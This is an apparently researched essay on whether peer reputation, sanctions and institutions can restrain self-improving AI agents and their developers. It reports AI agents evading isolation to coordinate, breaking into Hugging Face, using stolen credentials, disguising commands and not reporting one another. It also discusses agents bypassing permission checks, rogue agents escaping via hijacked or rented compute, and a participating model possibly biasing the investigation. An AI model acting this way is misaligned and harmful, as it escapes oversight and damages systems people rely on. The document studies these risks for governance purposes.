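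In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part of an agent that solves tasks and the part that modifies agents into one program, which can edit both parts. The underlying language model stays the same, and in the main experiments the agents can't change how the system evaluates them or chooses which agents to modify. Over 100 rounds, the agents' median score at predicting which research papers a conference had accepted rose from 0 to 0.71. The first version scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of this gain was trivial. The agents also added a performance tracker and a lasting memory to their own code.

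One of those memories shows that progress was uneven. Version 64 judged 61% of the papers correctly, but by version 66 accuracy had fallen to 52%. After a series of successful changes, one had overcorrected an earlier fault, and the agent was accepting 94% of papers. It discovered the problem from the results of tests it could not alter.

A further experiment compared skill at tasks with skill at self-improvement. Agents that had improved themselves on paper review and robotics had 50 rounds to produce a good grader of olympiad mathematics. Transferring only the part that modifies agents raised the score by 0.62, while transferring only the part that solves tasks raised it by 0.10, though the second estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 0 to 0.56. Success at tasks was therefore a poor guide to success at improving agents.

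This result applies less directly to the coding agent, since repairing software and editing its own code are both programming. Its record is some evidence that its changes to itself would work, but a record of how its earlier changes to itself turned out would be more relevant. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar approach in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants). But such systems select for task performance, and a change can improve performance while making the agent less safe.

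*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents which had collected experience only from harmless tasks behaved less safely when they used that experience in high-stakes situations, even though their models' weights had not changed. The study attributes this to the content of the experience, which teaches agents how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them.

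Changing an agent's weights can also make it less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), every model that trained on data it had generated itself became less safe. An agent that practised using a computer on tasks from its own curriculum also became less safe in most of the risk categories tested. These benchmark results don't show how often deployed agents deteriorate. But they raise a serious problem for reputation gates, because the same harmless tasks can make an agent less safe while earning it good reports that raise its score.

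Selecting among proposed updates can make this worse. In an example from Gong and colleagues, one update leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another 30% of the time. Choosing between them at random would give an average rate of 20%, but an evaluator that rewards finished work and ignores broken rules might always choose the riskier update, raising the rate to 30%. For instance, the coding agent might find a way around a permission check, finish its task faster, and store the trick as a skill for later tasks.

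### Judging the change instead of the agent

Another approach is to test each proposed change and disregard the reputation of whoever proposed it. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, requires developers to write the tests for a new ability before they build it. The system can also propose changes to its own safety policy, which go through these checks:

1. The proposal has to use a format that can express only policy rules, such as a risk threshold or a blocked category of action. The format has no terms for the tests or the software that judges the proposal, so the system can't even ask to change them.
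2. The proposal has to predict its own effect. If the prediction doesn't match the measured effect on past cases, the system rejects it.
3. Fixed tests, including a collection of attacks, check how the new policy performs.
4. Software determines whether the change makes the policy stricter or looser, whatever the proposer claims. A stricter policy that passes can take effect automatically, while a looser one always needs human approval.

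In a demonstration, the system proposed lowering the notification threshold from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. The change took effect without human approval because it made the policy stricter by triggering more notifications.

A later version of the gate also evaluates changes meant to make the system more capable. It accepts a change only if independent checks show that the system gives more correct answers and the change can be undone in one step. In one run, a small model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected a change that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

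Soni built the system, designed the tests and reported the results, and acknowledges this self-grading as a basic limitation. A program checked the acceptance rule against all 72 possible inputs in a simplified model. That is good evidence that the rule works as intended, but it can't show that the tests measure the right things. A change that made the model both more accurate and more willing to break rules might pass if no test covered the rule-breaking.

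It is also easier to tell whether a change is stricter or looser when it alters a number than when it alters wording. If the coding agent proposes to run the full tests only when it has changed more than ten files, the new rule is clearly looser. An instruction to be more decisive is harder to classify, although in Tallam's experiment that kind of edit made an agent less thorough. A cautious gate would send every change it can't classify to a human, and that could include most changes to an agent's instructions.

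Changes that pass separately can also be dangerous together. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a new software package followed by a change of settings. Each is harmless alone, but together they open a connection to the internet. A gate would have to test the whole agent after each change, and even then it could miss a problem that appears only in an unusual situation.

### Where a record is useful

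Earned autonomy can still be a good idea. Zhang and Zhang defend it below a ceiling because the ceiling limits the harm from a mistake. If an agent fakes its entire record, the worst outcome is that it gets all the authority under the ceiling, which the principal has already accepted as a possibility. Relying on the record only has to work better than giving all agents the same authority, even if some attacks on the record succeed. It can also save principals from approving the same safe action hundreds of times.

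Suppose a human review costs $20 and would catch any breach. If an agent has made 300 documentation changes without a breach, its breach rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. If a bad documentation change costs $500 to repair, that rate would mean an average loss of $5 per change, so skipping the review is worthwhile. If a bad change to the login system could cost $1 million, the same rate would mean an average loss of $10,000. Skipping review there would make sense only if the breach rate were below one in 50,000, and showing that would take about 150,000 clean tasks. Documentation changes therefore fall under the ceiling for unreviewed changes, but login changes still need review.

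Agents also tend to accumulate authority, because the evidence that qualified them for a power remains. An agent gradually reaches its ceiling and stays there. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing powers that the agent hasn't used for a while. This limits the damage from an ordinary mistake, but not from a determined attacker, who could earn the powers back the same way.

They have no general method for choosing the ceiling, and it is unclear which parts of a record best predict whether an agent will handle a power safely.

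An agent's record could determine how many changes to itself the agent may propose and how soon a reviewer considers them. A good record could also let the agent adopt minor changes immediately, such as a note about the project's naming style. Gong and colleagues recommend separating the authority to approve lasting changes from the ability to propose them, and warn that a separate reviewer may still have the same blind spots as the proposer. No reputation would entitle an agent to change the tests, the permissions or the approval process.

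Even a well-chosen ceiling can become too high as an agent improves. It limits the kinds of effect an agent can have, but a more capable agent can do more with the same permissions. Permission to merge to the development branch is riskier if the agent has learned to write back doors that no maintainer would recognise. A large gain in ability should therefore invalidate the old permission, even if it came from an improvement that passed every test.

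## Stopping agents that have lost trust or never registered

Cancelling a permission changes little if the agent can keep acting without it. Suppose the maintainers find a back door in the coding agent's work, and the agent's reputation score falls sharply. They can refuse to deal with the agent, withdraw its permissions, or cut off its computing power. These sanctions need different things to work, and some of them can't stop the agent from rewriting itself.

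### Three sanctions

Others can boycott an agent: peers can refuse to deal with it, reviewers can ignore its changes and customers can stop hiring it. A boycott works only if they recognise the agent and know its record, and if the agent needs something from them. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises Hall's argument that an advanced AI usually would need others. An AI that spent its resources only on improving itself would fall behind the rest of society, so it does better to sell what it is good at and buy the rest. If Hall is right, a boycott slows an agent's self-improvement by cutting off its income and suppliers. But it can't prevent self-modification, because an agent doesn't need anyone's cooperation to edit a file on its own computer. Hall also thinks that a community of AIs could improve rapidly by trading with each other, so a boycott would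 be less effective if enough shunned agents formed their own market.

To withdraw an agent's permissions, someone has to run a check that the agent can't avoid, such as the login to the project's repository. An administrator who runs this check can withdraw permissions without anyone else's cooperation. The administrator can also make the agent's instructions and memory read-only if they are on the company's server, but an agent that has copied itself to another computer can still edit the copy.

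Cutting off all of an agent's computing power prevents self-modification, because a program that isn't running can't change itself. This requires control of every machine the agent could use. It also stops all the agent's legitimate work, so it does more harm than withdrawing one permission if the agent is halfway through repairing a payment system.

### When one agent is far ahead

If an agent resists, the enforcers must be strong enough to impose the sanction. In *Trustworthy Computing*, Reay therefore wants the posse's members to stay close in ability. He gives the example of a thousandfold leap in efficiency. If we assign each of the 20 members an ability of 1 unit and the rogue 1,000, the posse has only 20 × 0.9 = 18 units when every member lends 90% of its resources to the fight.

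Even that figure is generous because it assumes that abilities add up. Twenty average chess players who pool their ideas don't become twenty times as good. If abilities did add up, the posse would need 1,112 members to match the rogue. The posse can also lose its advantage gradually, without any sudden discovery. If one AI's ability grows 10% a month relative to the others', it will have more than 18 times their ability after 31 months.

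The posse could still win if the Gateway, which controls access to the shared computers, could cut off the rogue's computing power. In the example, it would have to cut off almost all of it. Cutting off 99% would leave the rogue with 10 units, fewer than the posse's 18, but cutting off only 98% would leave it with 20.

The Gateway only grants or withholds access under agreed rules, so it can be much less capable than the agents it controls. It can stop an agent by denying it computing power, unless the agent can break the Gateway's software or persuade a human to override it.

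Without that control, the posse depends on its Sheriff, the program that hunts rogues. To beat this rogue, the Sheriff would need more than 1,000 units, over 55 times what the posse can gather. The posse, already too weak to stop the rogue, would be unable to stop a Sheriff that powerful.

Reay defends the Sheriff on the grounds that its job is short, so its understanding of its values has little time to drift from what its programmers intended. A Sheriff permanently responsible for catching rogues might decide to alter humanity, or the way computers work, so that no more appeared. The Sheriff also has to improve only enough to catch one rogue, which may be far less than an AI would need to run the world.

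This defence depends on the task having a clear end. Under Reay's standard, the Sheriff should stop when reducing the risk from that rogue further is no longer worth the effort. But a rogue can hide copies of itself, and the posse may be unable to check the Sheriff's estimate of how many are left. The Sheriff would then decide for itself when the emergency was over. A fixed deadline, after which the Gateway cuts off the Sheriff too, would be safer, but it works only if the Sheriff still needs the Gateway's computers.

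### Courts and markets as enforcers

Humans already use law and trade to restrain people and companies that are stronger than any one of their victims. Sotala and Yampolskiy review proposals to do the same with AGI, which they define as AI that performs at or above human level in a wide variety of fields. Hanson wants a legal framework that both humans and AGIs have an interest in upholding. Humans would then need to care less about AGIs' goals, as long as the AGIs respected property rights. Younger people could band together and take retirees' savings, but they don't, and AGIs might similarly let humanity "retire" on its wealth.

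Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that this would last. Once humans had little power, AGIs might have no reason to keep them around, even for the gains from trade. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had replaced many. Every horse could still have been employed at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered its feed. An AGI might also eliminate humans and replace them with a better trading partner.

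An AGI could do great harm without breaking any property rules. It could sell people addictive products, or trick them into a series of trades that left them with almost nothing. If the code of conduct required only that both sides agree to each trade, peers would have no breach to report and the AGI's reputation would not fall.

Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that plans to integrate AGIs into society need strong enforcement to keep unsafe ones from gaining significant power. Humans and simpler AIs could not enforce this indefinitely, because even a gradual transition would eventually give AGIs great power. The enforcers would therefore have to be AGIs with reliably good values, which somebody would first have to know how to build. The transition would also have to be slow, since a small group of AGIs that gained power quickly could take control before such enforcers were in place. Sotala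 and Yampolskiy therefore think it is better to work on making AGIs safe in the first place.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes reputation can replace safe design. Reay's Sheriff reduces the problem slightly, since it has to be safe for only one short task. The problem is also less serious for agents that their owners can still switch off. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Sandberg's view that legal and economic controls are inadequate alone but make a strategy more robust when combined with others.

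### Agents outside the system

The rogue agents discussed so far are known to the community, but others may never register. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can also remove the model's guardrails. An agent built on such a model can rewrite itself on a private computer without asking anyone.

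The best closed models have only a short lead over open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

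These estimates depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have tuned open models to the public questions, in which case the public tests understate the lag.

Even ten months is not long. If a community withholds a dangerous ability from registered agents that haven't earned enough trust, unregistered agents may have it within a year. Some open models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

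Even a short lag helps the enforcers if they use the best closed models, because outsiders should then usually be a little weaker. A thousandfold gap in the outsiders' favour is therefore unlikely without a sudden discovery. But the estimates of the lag compare models, and an agent's strength also depends on its computing power.

Sotala and Yampolskiy note that an AGI could save its money and rent a lot of computing power for a short time. An agent that normally spends $10 an hour could save for a month and spend about $7,300 in a single hour. If a supplier had enough machines, the agent would have about 730 times its usual computing power for that hour. If ability grew in proportion, the agent would easily exceed the posse's 18 units without making any discovery. The other members could rent machines too, but they would have to notice the threat first.

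An agent could also hijack computers. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates that the largest networks of hijacked computers ranged from a few thousand to 350,000 machines. The Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Peers that need an hour to agree on a sanction would be too slow to contain an agent that spread that fast.

Refusing to deal with unregistered agents also works only if nearly everyone takes part. Suppose any of 100 providers can supply the service an agent needs, and each independently has a 95% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them refuse is only 0.6%. Even if each has a 99.9% chance of refusing, the agent has almost a 10% chance of finding a willing provider. Providers can also profit from breaking the boycott by charging a shunned agent more. A community that follows stern judging would give these providers a bad rating too,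 but that only matters to providers that need the community's business.

An unregistered agent still can't merge code into the maintainers' project, because they control the repository and can reject its changes no matter where the agent runs. A community can therefore protect its own property from outsiders much more easily than it can stop them from modifying themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy set a demanding standard for self-modification. They say that to avoid a catastrophe, most or nearly all AGIs must be safe, or something must prevent the others from doing considerable harm.

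### Whether peers restrain each other

Even where peers have the power to stop an agent, they may join it instead. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

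Very few agents objected. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but continued to use stolen credentials. A third asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a computer they had broken into. A peer vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agent dropped the idea. This is one case on a side issue, but it shows that a peer's objection can stop an agent from acting.

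No agent reported the attack. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans about misconduct, but none tried. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, or saw no easy way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the agents' own message board, where many readers were taking part in the attack.

Peers sometimes made misconduct easier. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often pressured each other to risk failing their own tasks for the benefit of the group. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing each other's actions, but they mostly used their influence over each other to help the group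 cheat.

If the same share of Reay's posse went rogue, about 12 members would be rogues and only 8 would be left to stop them. If those 8 lent 90% of their resources, they could provide 7.2 units, compared with 18 in the earlier example.

The attack slowed when many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but did not confirm this. Activity had already fallen significantly by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, according to METR (2026), the research nonprofit where two of the three investigators work. One agent with an expired access token considered making a new one, then decided to wait. Withdrawing an agent's permissions therefore has to include removing its means of getting new ones.

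The incident is a limited guide to how a community of different agents would behave. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so their 700 decisions to join were far from independent. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from peers. Many had impossible tasks, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. They also had no reputation to lose, so the incident doesn't test whether a reputation gate would have deterred them. But it is strong evidence against assuming that agents will report each other without an incentive or an obvious way to do so.

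### The case for different enforcers

Suppose five agents watch the repository, and each has a 50% chance of reporting a back door. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody reports it is about 3%. If all five run on the same model and always make the same decision, the chance is 50%, the same as with one agent. A community should therefore choose enforcers with different models, developers and principals.

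The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had the same problem. Because there was too much material to read in six days, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. It often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was. The investigators did not notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have caught a lie. The transcripts were also partly unreliable, since agents had disguised some commands in about 7% of them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage by the model this time, but expects that to change.

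A second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would have had to give it access to confidential transcripts. Different models can still share blind spots if they learned from similar data. They may also disagree about what counts as an offence, as language models do when judging whether it is acceptable to refuse to help a cheat. Requiring all enforcers to agree could then make enforcement too slow or too lenient, while letting any one of them impose a sanction would punish more innocent agents. One compromise is to let any enforcer pause a risky action but require several different ones to agree before an agent permanently loses its permissions.

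Diversity also makes it harder to keep the enforcers equal in strength. Companies release their best models at different times, so one member of a mixed group will often be ahead of the rest. Copies of a single model would be equally capable, but they might all go rogue together.

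## Who writes the code, judges breaches and binds developers

Before anyone can stop an agent for breaking the code of conduct, someone has to write the code and decide that the agent broke it. A reputation system needs people or programs to fill five offices:

- The rule-maker writes the code and amends it, for instance to say when an agent may delete a failing test.
- The registrar decides who may join, and links each agent to its principal.
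- The investigator finds out what happened after a report.
- The judge of appeals decides whether it was a breach, and can overturn a downgrade.
- The keeper of the record stores ratings and verdicts, corrects them, and controls who can read them.

One fair-minded maintainer can hold all five roles in a small project, but combining them is risky in a large market. A rule-maker who also judges can reinterpret a rule to suit the case, and an investigator who also judges has to admit a mistake to uphold an appeal. A dishonest record-keeper can undo everyone else's work by deleting a few entries.

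### A platform, a public authority or a protocol

A platform is a company that runs the repository or marketplace where agents work. A public authority gets its powers from a law. A decentralised protocol is a set of programs on a blockchain whose users vote on the rules. Each could fill the offices, with different weaknesses:

| | Platform | Public authority | Decentralised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
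| Accountability | To its owners, and to users who can afford to leave | To courts and legislators | Anyone can read the votes, but no one person is responsible |
| Capture | By its largest customers, or its own interest in selling agents | By companies that lobby it or hire its staff | By whoever collects the most votes |
| Cross-border reach | Wherever it has users, but only on its own service | Its own territory, and foreign companies that want to sell there | Worldwide, but only for agents that join |
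| Speed | Hours | Months or years | Seconds for automatic sanctions, longer for votes |

Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, argue for a protocol instead of a central regulator, which can exclude people, be influenced by companies, or become a single point of failure. Their proposed system, ETHOS, would have a global registry that places agents in four risk tiers. Governments, developers, auditors, civil society groups and users would vote on the rules, and experts or participants with a good reputation could have more votes. If an agent breached a standard, software could revoke its certificate without waiting for a human.

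Weighting votes by reputation could let a different group, the participants with the best reputations, capture the rule-making. Suppose 100 participants have one vote each, and the 20 with the best reputations then get five each. Those 20 now hold 100 of 180 votes, a majority, and could write rules that protect their lead. Automatic sanctions carry another risk because they take effect quickly, so one faulty data feed could suspend 1,000 innocent agents before the first appeal. ETHOS would compare several data sources to reduce this risk, which helps unless they share the same error.

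*AgentCity* leaves final judgement to a panel of humans. The panel has at least five members, preferably seven, and excludes anyone linked to an agent in the case. Each member posts a stake. To bribe enough members of a seven-person panel, an attacker would have to cover five stakes, which would cost about 71% of the value of the project the panel oversees. *AgentCity* calls such a bribe economically irrational, but an attacker who could take the project's whole value would still keep about 29% of it. A competitor might also gain from the verdict in other markets.

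Judges also cost money. Under AgentCity's default settings, fees and forfeited stakes bring in $51,000 a month, while governance rewards, insurance and other payments total $98,700. Humans would have to change the settings to close the gap. The paper's experiment has not been run, and its language model has not been chosen, so nobody knows how well such a panel would work.

Based on this comparison, different bodies should hold these roles. A platform already has the logs, so it can investigate quickly, but it shouldn't hear appeals against its own decisions. An independent panel could hear them, with a public court as the last resort, because only a court can compel witnesses and collect damages from someone who has left the market. If several parties keep copies of the record, none of them can change it without the others noticing.

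### An appeal against a downgrade

Suppose the coding agent has 18 good reports and 2 bad ones, and may merge without review while its score is at least 0.8. Four competing agents report it. Three say it deleted a failing test, and the fourth says it merged a different change without running the tests. The agent's score falls from 0.86 to 0.73, and the platform withdraws the permission. The principal's income from the agent drops from $1,000 a month to $200, and the principal appeals.

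The panel should exclude the platform's staff, the competitors' principals and anyone else who would pick up the lost work. A good reputation isn't enough to qualify a judge, since the competitors may have excellent reputations. ETHOS would use reputation to choose the people who verify evidence, so it would need a separate rule on conflicts of interest.

The best evidence is the changes themselves, the test results before and after, and the instructions the agent had that day, rather than either side's account. Chaffer and colleagues expect an unalterable record of an agent's inputs and outputs to end disputes over the facts. Such a record would prove that the agent deleted the test, but not whether the test was obsolete. A maintainer with no stake in the case could find out by restoring the test and checking whether it detects a real fault.

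Suppose the deleted test turns out to be obsolete, but the fourth complaint is true. The panel strikes out the three reports about the deletion, the score rises to 0.83, and the agent gets its permission back. If deleting the test had been a breach, the panel should have counted it once, because all three reports describe the same act. The score would then have been 0.79, just too low for the agent to regain its permission.

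The appeal took two months and cost the principal $1,600. If the three mistaken reporters had to repay it, each would owe about $533. A witness 90% sure of its report would then lose $53 on average by giving a warning that mostly benefits others, so it would probably stay silent. It is fairer to charge only reporters who lied or didn't bother to check, and to cover honest mistakes from a fund that all members pay into. The platform could also pay a share if it withdrew the permission without hearing the principal, which would give it a reason to look at the evidence first. In urgent cases, the platform could put the agent back under human review until the panel decides.

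The true complaint raises the question of whether an old breach can expire. With the earlier figures for the coding agent's income, a breach costs about $9,000 if it counts for one year, about $36,000 if it counts for five, and $79,200 if it counts forever. The expiry date therefore limits the size of the bribe that reputation can deter, even when peers catch every breach. A skipped test could reasonably stop counting after a year of clean work, but a deliberate back door should count for much longer, and against the principal as well as the agent.

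Expiry is difficult on a blockchain. ETHOS would keep permanent records. A later entry could mark a breach as expired, but anyone could still read the original and refuse to deal with the agent because of it. A platform can delete the entry, but it could also delete breaches for customers who pay. A public log of deletions that leaves out the contents of the entries would make paid deletions easier to detect.

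### Newcomers and dissenters

Established members gain from rules that keep newcomers out, and even neutral-looking rules can do this. In AgentCity, agents bid for tasks, and 60% of a bid's score depends on the agent's reputation multiplied by how well its skills fit the task. The other 40% depends on how far its price is below the budget. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5. To beat an equally skilled agent that has a reputation of 0.9 and asks for 90% of the budget, the newcomer has to ask for less than 30%. If the established agent asks for less than 60%, the newcomer can't win even by working for free.

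AgentCity limits concentration, but only by stopping any one agent from taking more than about 63% of the tasks in a market of at least 15. Other established agents could take all the rest. Reserving some low-risk tasks for newcomers would help more directly, though somebody would have to check that the newcomers weren't old agents with new names.

Majorities can also punish members who have harmed nobody. They might punish the coding agent for declining to work on gambling software, writing in an unusual style, or voting against a popular rule. Under Johnson's scoring rule, a reviewer that votes against the majority a fifth of the time scores near 0.8, about the same as a contributor whose work the community rejects a fifth of the time.

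One protection is to require every bad report to name the rule the agent broke and the harm it did to someone else. Complaints about style could go into a separate score that doesn't affect what the agent is allowed to do. Another protection is to prevent the majority from changing some rules. In AgentCity, agents vote on what work to do, but only humans can change how the system evaluates agents, so a majority of agents can't make dissent an offence. That doesn't help if the humans are intolerant themselves. AgentCity also checks for agents that vote too much alike, since they may be colluding, but agents that run on the same model may agree without colluding.

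### Developers as members of the community

Conditions on self-improvement have to bind developers as well as agents, because developers make the most important changes to agents. The coding agent may obey every rule about editing its own instructions, and its developer can still train a new model that behaves differently. The developer also chooses the training data, decides how much of the work to leave to AI, and can start a thousand new agents that never agreed to the code.

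Developers have peers too, and peers in other fields have punished serious breaches. In the Stanford HAI interview *Rob Reich* (2022), the philosopher recalls that biologists agreed not to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos. When one researcher did so anyway, conferences withdrew their invitations, journals refused his papers, and China eventually imprisoned him. Reich knew of almost nobody in AI who had suffered anything similar. He also thought that one company's code of conduct achieves little, because the same bad practices can continue elsewhere. The CRISPR case also shows the limits of ostracism, which came after the embryos had been edited, and only a state could imprison the researcher.

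### A pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a more direct test of whether reputation restrains developers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities and listed the safeguards each would require. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the pledge put more of the company's reputation at stake, because deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators.

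The pledge always had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

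On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Tests often can't show whether a model has passed a threshold. Claude models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and by the time longer laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available.
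- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. A report by the research organisation RAND describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new version keeps the existing safeguards and has Anthropic publish Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but doesn't treat as firm commitments.

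Critics object that Anthropic replaced a rule with its own judgement. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is basically giving up on hard barriers to releasing models and relying on arguments that it finds reasonable. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and fear that competitors will weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. But on balance they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it probably wouldn't have kept.

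The episode is evidence against relying on reputation alone. Anthropic lost some people's trust, but that loss was too small to outweigh the prospect of falling behind. A record of breaches would not have shown the change either, because Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached the higher levels. A company or agent that can amend the code before breaching it can keep a perfect record.

Reputation did have some effect when less was at stake. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build the safeguards it activated in May 2025, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes one way this can work. He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies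 soon become much more interested in the practice. But the only evidence is his own account, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that candidates may praise whatever they think will get them hired. It is also much easier for a company to copy a practice that attracts staff than to give up the lead.

In a later revision, in April 2026, Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, according to the policy's list of changes. The statement does not commit Anthropic to pausing. Another revision that month strengthened outside review by letting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

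Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its own threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, meeting the threshold commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, but doesn't require it to stop.

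### What binds developers now

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission influence over foreign developers that want European customers. Rules about what a company sells are harder to apply to a model it uses only internally to build the next one.

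In the United States, most binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Illinois has a law on audits. Publishing a plan gives a developer's reputation a better factual basis, but the developer still decides much of what the plan contains. Anthropic meets its legal duties with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an October 2026 dispute in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, complained that this document contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

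Other commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower development. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which cannot be enforced in court but provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

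In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Whether or not the proposal was sincere, a leading company has the same conflict of interest as an established agent that writes the rules for newcomers.

Anthropic has begun to carry out its pledge. Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, have had employee-like access, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. They can see much that a customer or competitor can't, so they come closer to an independent investigator than anything in the original policy. However, because the arrangement is voluntary, they have no power to stop a training run.

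On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would supply that power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts:

- Developers would assess risks before they train a new leading model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
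- Every leading developer would have to accept embedded evaluators, in a system modelled on bank supervision.
- A much more capable new model could not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except through safety work.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the levels.

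The law would apply only to the leading companies and would let states set stricter rules. Amodei now says that voluntary commitments are not enough, because a single company that ignores them could endanger the public. Meanwhile, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day waiting period of its own. Diario TI says Amodei presents these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could end them as it ended the pledge to pause.

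If a company takes 120 days to build each model and needs that model to start the next one, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep working on the successor during the wait.

Some critics want much more. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. According to Punto Informatico, a law on AI development may have better prospects in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but President Trump could veto it.

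None of these laws, pledges and proposals makes self-improvement depend on peer reputation. Amodei's waiting period comes closest to restricting self-improvement, but it would be the same for developers with clean records and those with a history of accidents. A regulator could shorten it for developers with good records, but if the regulator relied on peers for those records, a handful of direct competitors would be deciding how fast each of them may advance.
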